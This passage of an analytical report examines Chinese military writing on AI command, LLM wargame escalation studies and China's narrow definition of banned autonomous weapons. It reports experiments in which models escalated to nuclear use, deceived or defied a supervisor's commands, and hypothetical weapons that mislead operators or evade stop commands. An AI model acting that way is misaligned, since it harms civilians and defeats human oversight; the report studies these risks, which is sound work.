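Yet the newspaper also published a forecast in which AI takes over command in three phases. In the first, a language model that has studied past wars answers a commander's questions about similar battles. In the second, it follows the commander's guidance to draft plans for reconnaissance, firing and eventually whole operations. In the third, it works through planning and combat together and dominates battlefield decisions. The article cited AI's high scores in law and biology exams as evidence that it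 had a good chance of surpassing most commanders.

### The attraction of AI command

Chinese authors often call AI a "double-edged sword", but most of those in Bresnick's 2024 study still want the PLA to build it. They think it offers the best chance of defeating a stronger opponent. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Wang and colleagues quote Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District, who claims that intelligent combat systems can "see, understand, learn, and think" and so shorten the time between seeing a target and attacking it.

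Of the 370 articles Takagi read, 132 were about intelligentization, including 40 on military decision-making and 27 on uncrewed weapons. He argues that PLA writers know about AI's weaknesses, contrary to what some American experts believe, but expect AI to create new forms of war in which today's problems may no longer matter. One article compared these problems to horse manure in early 20th-century London, which seemed an insoluble problem until motor cars replaced the city's 300,000 horses. The analogy is weak for escalation, because cars removed the source of the manure, whereas faster and more autonomous forces would add to the causes of escalation that other Chinese authors describe.

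A more practical reason for wanting AI command is that the PLA doubts its own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or manage surprises. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for these perceived weaknesses.

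Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College has argued that a model cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limitations and establish who is accountable. An officer who cannot judge a situation alone will also find it hard to judge a computer's account of it, so software that compensates for weak officers is safer when stronger officers use it.

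Nouwens (2025) argues in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the Communist Party's leadership could also turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty if corruption continues among senior officers. An order from Beijing passes through many officers, any of whom might delay it, distort it or send back a false report. A "command brain", as Chinese specialists call an AI system that helps direct operations, could reduce the number of people on whom the party depends.

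Nouwens presents this as a possibility and does not claim that party leaders have given it as their reason. The evidence that the PLA wants to make up for incompetence is more direct, since "five incapables" is the PLA's own phrase. Nouwens also describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect, held back by political risk, bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people.

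The party's desire for control may also limit the military's use of AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) expects Beijing to use AI first to disrupt enemy command, then to direct its own weapons and plan tactical and operational moves. He thinks it will hesitate for some time to use AI for strategic or political decisions, because the technology is immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight political control. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit how much it benefits from decision-support systems.

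The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different ranks. Party leaders might welcome software that replaces the judgment of a brigade commander they distrust, but refuse software that replaces their own. Escalation would still be a danger, because incidents between ships or aircraft begin with lower-ranking commanders.

Replacing officers whose loyalty is in doubt with software also raises a new question of loyalty, because people still have to train the software, maintain it and protect it from intruders. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles or reports specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI and suggested that the PLA may simply assume its systems are politically reliable.

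Nouwens expects the risk of escalation to rise if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because how its decisions are formed and what data they draw on are poorly understood. The loyalty argument adds another danger. An officer who delays an order to fire may be disloyal in the party's view, but he may also be one of the "human firewalls" that the US Air Force thinks could stop an incident from becoming a war. A system built to remove disloyal delays would also remove delays that could prevent escalation.

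### From journals to purchases

Purchasing records are a useful check on the journals because they show what PLA units have asked companies to supply. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and concentrated on those for command, intelligence and targeting systems. Some requests were for software to forecast political tensions and social unrest from news, social media and business data. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

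The CSET researchers worry that forecasting software could complicate deterrence and crisis management. An American president might give a stern speech to reassure an ally while privately telling Beijing that no attack was coming. A Chinese leader could weigh the two messages against each other, but a program drawing mostly on public sources would have only the speech to analyse, along with any rumours and fabricated videos that followed it.

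The requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and CSET identified none for a major weapon. The documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation. CSET has also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years, but a contract does not prove that a system works or has reached troops. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of AI speeding up the PLA's decision cycle, but no evidence of concrete use for that purpose.

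None of this research traces a decision to buy or not buy something to an article about escalation. In his 2024 study, Bresnick makes no claim about the influence of the researchers he cites. The PLA may be using experiments that last a few months to find faults before it buys on a large scale, which would be a sensible response to untrustworthy technology, or it may be using them to field software quickly. The published requests don't show which.

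If the PLA followed all the advice in the journals, it would test its AI more thoroughly but probably also deploy more of it. The researchers recommend explainable algorithms, better data, common technical standards, standard test sets and dedicated test sites. Bresnick mentions at least one who explicitly urges caution in applying military AI. Many of the others treat untrustworthy AI partly as a problem of military effectiveness, because soldiers will not use a system they do not trust.

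### Newer articles and foreign readers

More recent PLA writing seems less concerned with escalation. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They found little attention to escalation or to "uncontrolled AI agency", their nearest term for misalignment. They found plenty about other dangers, including hidden backdoors, fake signals, AI that invents facts, and mistakes that users overlook because no human would make them. Some authors feared "information cocoons", in which officers see only the explanations an algorithm has selected.

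Part of the difference from CSET's findings comes from the choice of journals. The RAND researchers concentrated on 16 mostly technical publications, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*, and found articles about engineering. None of the 16 is among the seven journals that supplied the most articles to Bresnick's 2024 study. Bresnick searched for terms such as "strategic stability" and found writers who worry about it. Wang and colleagues suggest other explanations: PLA researchers may lack interest in the risks, underestimate them, discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or leave them to civilian specialists.

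The RAND study is still useful because it suggests that the people who design targeting software seldom treat escalation as part of their job. These technical journals contain no sign that the PLA has a body that checks how its automated systems would interact with an opponent's.

Yuan's May 2026 review of Chinese writing shows that the debate has continued, though he still relies on older articles for much of the review. His sources on how AI can speed up the decision cycle include one from March 2026, but the Chinese source he cites for the argument that opaque AI makes crises less stable is from 2022. A 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao addresses strategic stability, but it is about how American military AI affects relations between the United States and China.

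Despite their focus on the United States, articles in Chinese technical journals are an inefficient way to influence Washington, and many describe faults that a propagandist would leave out. Qian and Sheng's complaint about paper records makes the PLA look backward, as does the assessment by Xue Ying and Fang Chao of Tsinghua University that China's military AI was "still in its infancy". Such admissions are good evidence of what specialists believe.

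Warnings about an unnamed hegemon are weaker evidence, because they match Beijing's public criticism of the United States. Professor Shi may sincerely expect autonomous weapons to make war easier to start, but his example concerns American interventions and reveals little about what he thinks Chinese leaders would do with the same weapons. Official media are even weaker evidence of an internal debate. When Google relaxed its limits on military AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Wang and colleagues note that news reports and opinion pieces emphasize political correctness more than academic studies do, and may omit weaknesses that embarrass the party.

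Some of the concerns in Chinese journals may also come from American sources. One reviewer of Bresnick's 2024 study pointed out that Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss cyberattacks escalating into armed conflict, and that an author who did so might have been repeating an American argument. Several of the articles Bresnick relies on are about American programmes. When he describes concerns about explainability, robustness and training data, he repeatedly cites Zeng Zilin's study of how the US Army adopts AI. Such articles are weak evidence that the PLA has found the same faults in its own systems, though a Chinese officer who learned about these dangers from American experience may take them just as seriously.

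## The PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence

Chinese military journals rarely discuss misalignment, but two PLA academics, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, raised it in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, on 21 January 2025. In "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", they ask whether people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, and they want military AI to be "aligned" to human values. The article is mostly about other dangers and is not binding. But they are more open than the Pentagon's directive or NSPM-11 about the possibility that people might be unable to control a working AI system.

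### The authors and the page

Both authors belong to the College of Joint Operations at China's National Defence University, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu is a professor who held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Hu and Luo (2016), in *Wargaming*, discussed how wargames could support decisions about complex systems. Hu's expertise is therefore in command and wargaming rather than training AI models. Xi Jinping signed the order for one of Hu's military awards, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

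Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that scientists at the same college had built a "virtual commander", an AI system that takes supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. They confine it to the laboratory because, according to Chen, China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

The article appeared on page 7, in a section called Military Forum, as part of a column on intelligentized warfare that had run for more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Xi's instruction to study military affairs, war and fighting appeared above it, but the newspaper uses this banner routinely, so it is not evidence of endorsement. Editors check articles for consistency with military and party positions, so publication shows that the argument was permissible, but not that the PLA had adopted it. The Military Forum page of 7 May 2020 carried a heading that translates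 as "contending viewpoints", which suggests that the section was a place for debate (PLA Daily, 2020).

### From miscalculation to alignment

Rong and Hu begin by arguing that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They expect it to accelerate science and to make autonomous weapons so fast and numerous that defending against them becomes very difficult.

They then ask whether AGI could make war disappear. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better predictions might mean fewer wars. Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent many miscalculations, but they note that not all wars start that way and that AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable. They call the result an "artificial intelligence fog", after the fog of war. Accurate predictions could also make leaders overconfident. For example, a general might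 wait when his staff are unsure, but attack when a computer that is usually right gives him an 80 percent chance of winning.

If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, and each side has to fear that the other has reached the same conclusion. The resulting pressure to attack early could lead to escalation even if people made every decision, unlike machine-speed escalation, in which automated systems act before people can stop them.

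Rong and Hu also expect immature weapons to spread. They argue that AGI is easier to acquire and build into weapons than nuclear, biological or chemical technology, and that countries that lag behind may field systems before they are ready. They note that small and medium-sized countries have already rushed to buy drones after seeing them used in recent wars. The danger here is mainly technical failure, which competition makes more likely.

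In discussing deterrence, Rong and Hu focus on a dilemma about who should have the authority to fire. A country might, for example, announce that its AGI will attack any warship entering a strait. If a general must approve each launch, an opponent may bet that he will hesitate. If the software decides alone, the threat is more credible, but nobody can spare a ship that strayed in by accident. Rong and Hu conclude that withholding the authority to fire from AGI would greatly weaken the deterrent, but ask whether human lives can really be left to machines. Research outside China gives their conclusion about deterrence some support. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible precisely because they reduce human control.

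In that case a government would give up control on purpose. Rong and Hu describe AGI as fast and decisive, lacking empathy, and leaving very little room for manoeuvre. These traits create the danger of escalation. They add that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an opponent's capabilities.

Rong and Hu turn to misalignment only after this. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and mention research teams who think people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. "Can we truly control it?" they ask. Their concern is whether people could correct the system at all, even without a malfunction, a hacker or an opponent's automated forces. But they don't explain how an AGI would come to pursue the wrong goal, or describe a case in which one resists its operators.

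A later passage resembles this argument but is mostly about deception by an adversary. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that computers need not send killer robots because they could get humans to pull the trigger. Rong and Hu apply this idea mostly to cases in which AGI serves people with malicious intent, who could use it to fake battlefield information and manipulate a country's will to fight.

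Rong and Hu call for alignment near the end of a discussion of "human nature", by which they mean the culture, history, behaviour and values that shape human judgment. They argue that AI cannot fully replicate human nature, so people cannot hand over all ethical and political decisions to AI. They write that AI must stay under human control because people might misuse it in a moment of passion and because systems trained by humans will always have some bias. The first reason is odd, since it supports restraining people as well as machines. Neither reason deals with Hinton's point. If people cannot supervise a more intelligent system, telling them to keep control of it does not help. Rong and Hu also offer no way to test whether an AI is aligned or decide whose values it should follow.

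The article's recommendations are also more conventional than its questions. It recommends that the PLA embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, study it and strengthen oversight. Its first priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary that has it. In an afterword, the column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, adds that nobody can stop technological development and that whoever sees its potential most clearly will be better placed to win.

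### AGI or general-purpose AI?

Translation matters here because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a language model that drafts letters, writes code and summarizes reports. A Chinese plan to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* might be a plan to build a machine as capable as a human being, or just to use chatbots in factories.

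Foreign analysts disagree about Beijing's intentions partly because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson argued for the Jamestown Foundation that AGI had "quietly become central" to Chinese strategy, but he relied heavily on policy documents that use the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had pointed out the ambiguity that June. He saw little evidence of a state-led race to AGI, but acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

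Rong and Hu's article is less ambiguous. It gives the English acronym alongside the Chinese term at the start, then uses "AGI" throughout. An editor's note describes AGI as on a par with human intelligence. Chinese readers would therefore have understood it to mean something more ambitious than a versatile chatbot. Ye's afterword goes back to the Chinese term without the acronym, and "general-purpose AI" is a plausible translation there.

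Rong and Hu do not always make clear whether "AGI" means current or future systems. They call large language models a representative form of AGI and sometimes describe its effects in the present tense. Their remarks on battlefield intelligence could apply to current software. The passage about supervision is more clearly about future systems, because they begin it by imagining that AGI will one day surpass humans. The US Air Force told its members to consider AGI, but Rong and Hu go further by asking whether anyone could control it.

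### The wargame study they cite

Rong and Hu support their warning about the authority to fire with "wargaming research at Cornell University", in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even in a neutral posture. The study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), whose authors worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, not at Cornell. They posted the paper on a preprint server hosted by Cornell, and some news reports gave the university as its source. Rong and Hu probably relied on such a report.

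The researchers placed eight fictional countries in a simulated world for 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight countries, and a second summarized the consequences of their actions each day. The countries could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not reveal that the world was simulated. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting scenarios, for a total of 150 runs.

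They scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the beginning, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. The average score for GPT-3.5 in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Most models ended with higher scores than they started with, but most of those increases were not statistically significant.

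GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21 percent of its actions, or 1.2 times per simulation on average, and Llama-2-Chat in 0.20 percent. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, did so in about 7 percent, or some 20 times per simulation. It once explained an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5's stated reason for attacking a country that had just acquired nuclear weapons was more strategic, namely to remove the threat. Rong and Hu fear that AGI will encourage this kind of first strike.

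Their summary is therefore accurate about some of the models, but "neutral posture" is misleading. "Neutral" described a scenario in which no invasion or cyberattack had yet taken place. The countries still had conflicting goals, and some wanted to change the world order. In the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch #1*, Morris and Gao (2025) repeated the Cornell attribution and took the misunderstanding further by describing the models as "programmed to act neutrally".

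### What newer experiments found

The models in that study date from 2023, and researchers have since run similar experiments with better ones. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the study with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether users could make it less aggressive. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. However, they tested only one model, and their result also shows that a few words can greatly change its behaviour. A careless instruction, or one written by an intruder, might make a model more aggressive just as easily.

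Payne's experiment modelled how crises develop more realistically. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

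| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games but did not choose it in either. Payne had programmed occasional accidents that replaced a player's action with a more severe one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered a large but limited nuclear campaign, and an accident turned it into a full strategic attack. GPT-5.2 had already escalated the crisis so far that a single accident could cause all-out war. It was also far more cautious in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them, compared with all of the games with a deadline.

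The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender. This supports Rong and Hu's concern that AGI would leave little room for manoeuvre.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises, including one on Taiwan. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, and every model chose more severe actions. Yet the models' explanations mostly cited stability and cooperation. An officer who read only the explanations might not notice that the advice was becoming more aggressive.

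The language a model is prompted in or reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a country should launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 percent. Five models, including the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, chose to launch in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test prompts in Chinese, which the PLA would presumably use.

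*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, is more reassuring than the others about nuclear use but not about reliability. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions written by experts. On questions about escalation, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Three of the models were significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option when a question described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

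Two Chinese models were at the extremes. GLM chose nuclear threats or use most often, in 23 percent of answers, and ERNIE least often, in 8 percent. The average was 31 percent when models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that such differences may partly reflect real doctrine rather than bias.

The gap between under 2 percent in this experiment and 64 to 86 percent in Payne's is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted whole games, in which a model had many chances to use nuclear weapons against a rival that was also escalating. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Touchent's models decided after nine rounds of scripted escalation, with instructions to win and no mention of civilians. Together, these figures show that newer models can still escalate, and that their advice depends heavily on deadlines, wording and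 chance. They do not predict how often a military AI system would recommend a nuclear strike.

Most of these experiments test whether models give dangerous advice, not whether they disobey. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues is an exception. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), they ran 14,400 simulations, in which models engaged in catastrophic behaviour and deception on their own initiative, and stronger reasoning often made this more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that they tested 12 models and that some carried out simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Their study is much more relevant to Rong and Hu's question about supervision than the one Rong and Hu cited. It is evidence that models can disobey in a simulation without being more intelligent than their supervisors.

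### Two authors' opinion or a PLA view?

It is reasonable to read the article as more than a personal opinion, because Hu helped to build the PLA's wargaming systems, his university trains the PLA's top commanders, and party editors approved the text. *PLA Daily* had also published related concerns before. In May 2020 its Military Forum page carried warnings that human supervision of military AI might weaken greatly or disappear, that opponents with less time to decide would be more inclined to strike first, and that fear of falling behind would push countries to field unreliable systems. Articles from 2023 also mentioned uncrewed weapons acting against their operators' intentions. Rong and Hu added the idea that a system might be too intelligent to supervise.

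The case against is stronger. Rong and Hu mostly ask questions, and they propose no test, rule or limit on what the PLA may build. Their evidence on loss of control comes from Hinton, Harari and an American experiment they probably knew second-hand, not from Chinese military systems. Hu may have known of relevant PLA wargames and been unable to publish the results, but the article includes no wargame results.

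Other PLA-affiliated researchers described by Morris and Gao were more optimistic, arguing that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving perception, signalling and the speed of decisions. They also recognized that AI is opaque and may encourage pre-emptive attacks, and they wanted arms control agreements to cover it. Morris and Gao see an ongoing debate within the PLA, but the disagreement they describe is about deterrence and escalation, not whether people could supervise AGI.

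The article also had no visible follow-up. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command and surveillance networks. War on the Rocks, a US defence website, mentions a 2025 article arguing that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war, but this is a reason to keep people in charge rather than a warning that they might lose control.

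This silence is weak evidence, as silence usually is in China. Morris and Gao report that new rules on online military information took effect on 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the article appeared. The rules mainly threaten people who post pictures of ships and aircraft, and nothing connects them to Rong and Hu. But the rules give military authors another reason to be careful.

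## China's official definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons

Since 2018, Chinese diplomats and defence officials have used a very narrow definition of the autonomous weapons that countries should ban. They speak for the state, whereas Chinese officers and academics can write about dangers without committing their government. Two of the definition's five criteria describe loss of control directly: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and it learns in ways that people did not expect. But the ban would cover only weapons that meet all five, and almost no real weapon does.

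### The five characteristics

China presented the definition in April 2018 at UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists the five characteristics in the Chinese position paper:

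- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task";
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

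A weapon that nobody can stop is out of control, whatever the cause. Evolution is close to misalignment because the weapon may end up doing something its makers never intended, but it could also exceed expectations harmlessly, for example by learning to fly better in crosswinds. The list does not mention seizure by an adversary or escalation at machine speed. In the same paper, China recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway from human control", so by 2018 the Chinese state was openly acknowledging that weapons could escape human control.

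### Three weapons tested against the definition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The table compares a loitering munition that an operator can call off with two weapons that are harder to control.

| Characteristic | Loitering munition with an abort command | Swarm that has lost its data link | Weapon that keeps learning in the field |
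|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No | Arguable | Depends on the design |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes, in practice | Not while its stop command works |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | Only if learning ruins its ability to tell targets apart |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | Possibly |

The loitering munition is clearly outside the definition, because an operator can intervene and can stop it.

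Suppose a swarm of 40 drones sets out to destroy enemy radars, and jamming cuts its link halfway there, so nobody can recall it. The Chinese wording, "once started", seems to describe a weapon built with no way to stop it, rather than one that could be stopped until its link failed. Even on a broader reading, the swarm would be outside the definition because it attacks only radars and its software doesn't change in flight.

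If a weapon keeps learning, it is hard to judge whether it has exceeded human expectations. A developer who predicted only that it would "adapt to battlefield conditions" could claim that nothing it learned was unexpected. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) interprets evolution as machine learning that continues during operations, and points out that an enemy could manipulate it, for example by displaying decoys until the weapon learned to ignore real tanks. Even a weapon that learned in unexpected ways would fall outside the definition if its operator could switch it off.

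A weapon might also learn to get around its stop command, much as the air-defence battery learned to mislead its operators. Inspectors who examined the weapon before the battle would find a working stop command, conclude that the definition did not cover the weapon, and discover their mistake only when someone tried to stop it.

### Why almost nothing qualifies

*China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the five characteristics "essential features" and the definition "somewhat narrow". The definition is narrower than that suggests. Kania points out that no armed force appears to want a weapon that people cannot stop. An indiscriminate weapon would already violate the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It would also have little military value, since a weapon that attacks regardless of target will attack the side that launched it.

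Because a weapon must meet all five criteria to be banned, developers could avoid a ban by adding a stop command, restricting the weapon to one type of target, or freezing its software before launch. Even an anti-personnel mine would fall outside the ban because it does not learn, although it kills without human control, explodes under whoever steps on it, and, in many types, cannot be switched off from a distance.

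### Protection for China's own programmes?

Kania argues that a ban on weapons with these characteristics could be symbolic and could implicitly legitimize semi-autonomous and even fully autonomous weapons that lack one of them. On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, which would leave countries free to develop and stockpile the weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

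In October 2019, Chinese diplomats told the UN General Assembly that the world needed a binding agreement to "prevent automated killing by machines". The next month, Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out targeted strikes.

Kania links this pattern to what the PLA calls legal warfare, the use of law to constrain and discredit an opponent while avoiding constraints on oneself. She suggests Beijing may want to pressure democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion. Stokes also considers the policy ambiguous and thinks it leaves China free to field such weapons once the technology matures.

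These suspicions are reasonable, but the evidence for the motive is circumstantial. Announcing a swarm contest on the day of a diplomatic proposal shows that Beijing saw no conflict between the two, as one would expect if the definition never covered swarms. The United States and Russia rejected a ban in 2018, so China was offering slightly more than they were, even if the offer required it to give up almost nothing.

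Kania also gives a reason to think the fear behind the definition is real. The Chinese Communist Party hesitates to give its own officers much freedom, so it would have good reason to dislike a weapon that does not respond to orders.

The best defence of the definition is that it identifies the most dangerous class of weapon and leaves the rest to ordinary regulation. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) argues that autonomy in one part of an attack, such as observation, need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence. The paper takes as its model the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but not other military lasers.

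The definition also needs some combination of criteria, because each one alone would cover too many weapons. For instance, nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired, but few people would call it an autonomous weapon.

This is a reason to combine criteria, but not to require all five. A ban on lethal weapons that choose their own targets and cannot be stopped would need only three, and it could cover the swarm that lost its link. It would also cover weapons that any force expecting heavy jamming might want. China's 2022 paper says that weapons with all five characteristics are clearly "anti-human", but it does not explain why a weapon with only three or four should be exempt from the ban.

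### From suspending weapons to sorting them

In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a broader set of principles, the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. It says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Countries must therefore keep these weapons under human control, but need only try to ensure that humans can suspend them. If engineers tried to keep a link working through jamming and failed, their government could still say it had followed the suspension principle.

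The 2021 principles cover more kinds of loss of control than the five characteristics. They call on countries, especially major ones, to prevent miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts, and to avoid "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. They hold humans ultimately responsible for what AI does, and call for trained operators and secure data. The foreign ministry addresses them to "countries" in general and gives no orders to the PLA.

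The 2022 paper divides autonomous weapons into two classes. Unacceptable weapons have the five characteristics, and the paper states that countries could ban systems with "all of the five". Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they are always under human control, follow the law of war and "can be suspended by human beings at any time". The paper makes the ability to suspend a weapon part of the definition of an acceptable one, whereas in 2021 it was something countries should try to ensure.

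Many weapons fit neither class. The swarm that lost its link falls outside the unacceptable class because it chooses its targets carefully and does not learn, but it isn't acceptable either because nobody can suspend it. The 2022 paper doesn't specify how countries should treat such cases. A government that wants the swarm could most easily read the paper as requiring only national regulation for anything outside the banned class, and the paper lets countries choose their own measures according to their "national situation".

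China made small changes to the five characteristics in its 2022 paper. "Indiscriminate effect" became "indiscriminate killing", and the termination test now applies to the operation instead of the device. This could matter for a swarm, where an operator might be able to stop one drone but not the attack. China also wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons are "not limited to" these five, although adding more would make the banned class even smaller. It encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which suggests that it recognized the problem with "human expectations".

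Seven European countries proposed a similar two-part approach that year. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Their prohibition does not depend on whether the weapon learns or kills indiscriminately. The report notes that China's approach was different, although China and the seven countries appeared to agree on two classes.

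### The wording in 2025

China's next detailed statement, the Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), repeats that relevant weapons must be under human control but omits the earlier point that humans should be able to suspend them at any time. It also replaces the warning about escalation with a milder call to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations". China may not have meant to weaken its position, since the document refers approvingly to the 2021 principles. The document adds a proposal for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, which could be a useful safeguard, but it leaves legislation to each country and describes no Chinese tests.

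In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it would support negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Governments would first have to agree on how to characterize the weapons and what to regulate. Because China's own characterization excludes almost everything, this condition lets it support a treaty in principle for years without accepting limits on its programmes.

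China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. One of its main parts is titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields", so Beijing presents itself as a leader in making security rules for these fields. Such white papers are authoritative statements of policy, but they are not instructions to PLA units.

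That month China (2025) also described its approach to military AI in a paper for the annual meeting of the Geneva convention's members. It used the phrases "people centered" and "AI for good", and said military AI should help maintain peace, comply with the law and keep collateral casualties to a minimum, which most governments could accept without changing their weapons.

### What the defence ministry said about American AI

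The most vivid official Chinese warning about loss of control, on 11 March 2026, was about the United States. It came in response to a reporter's question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial AI and American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic.

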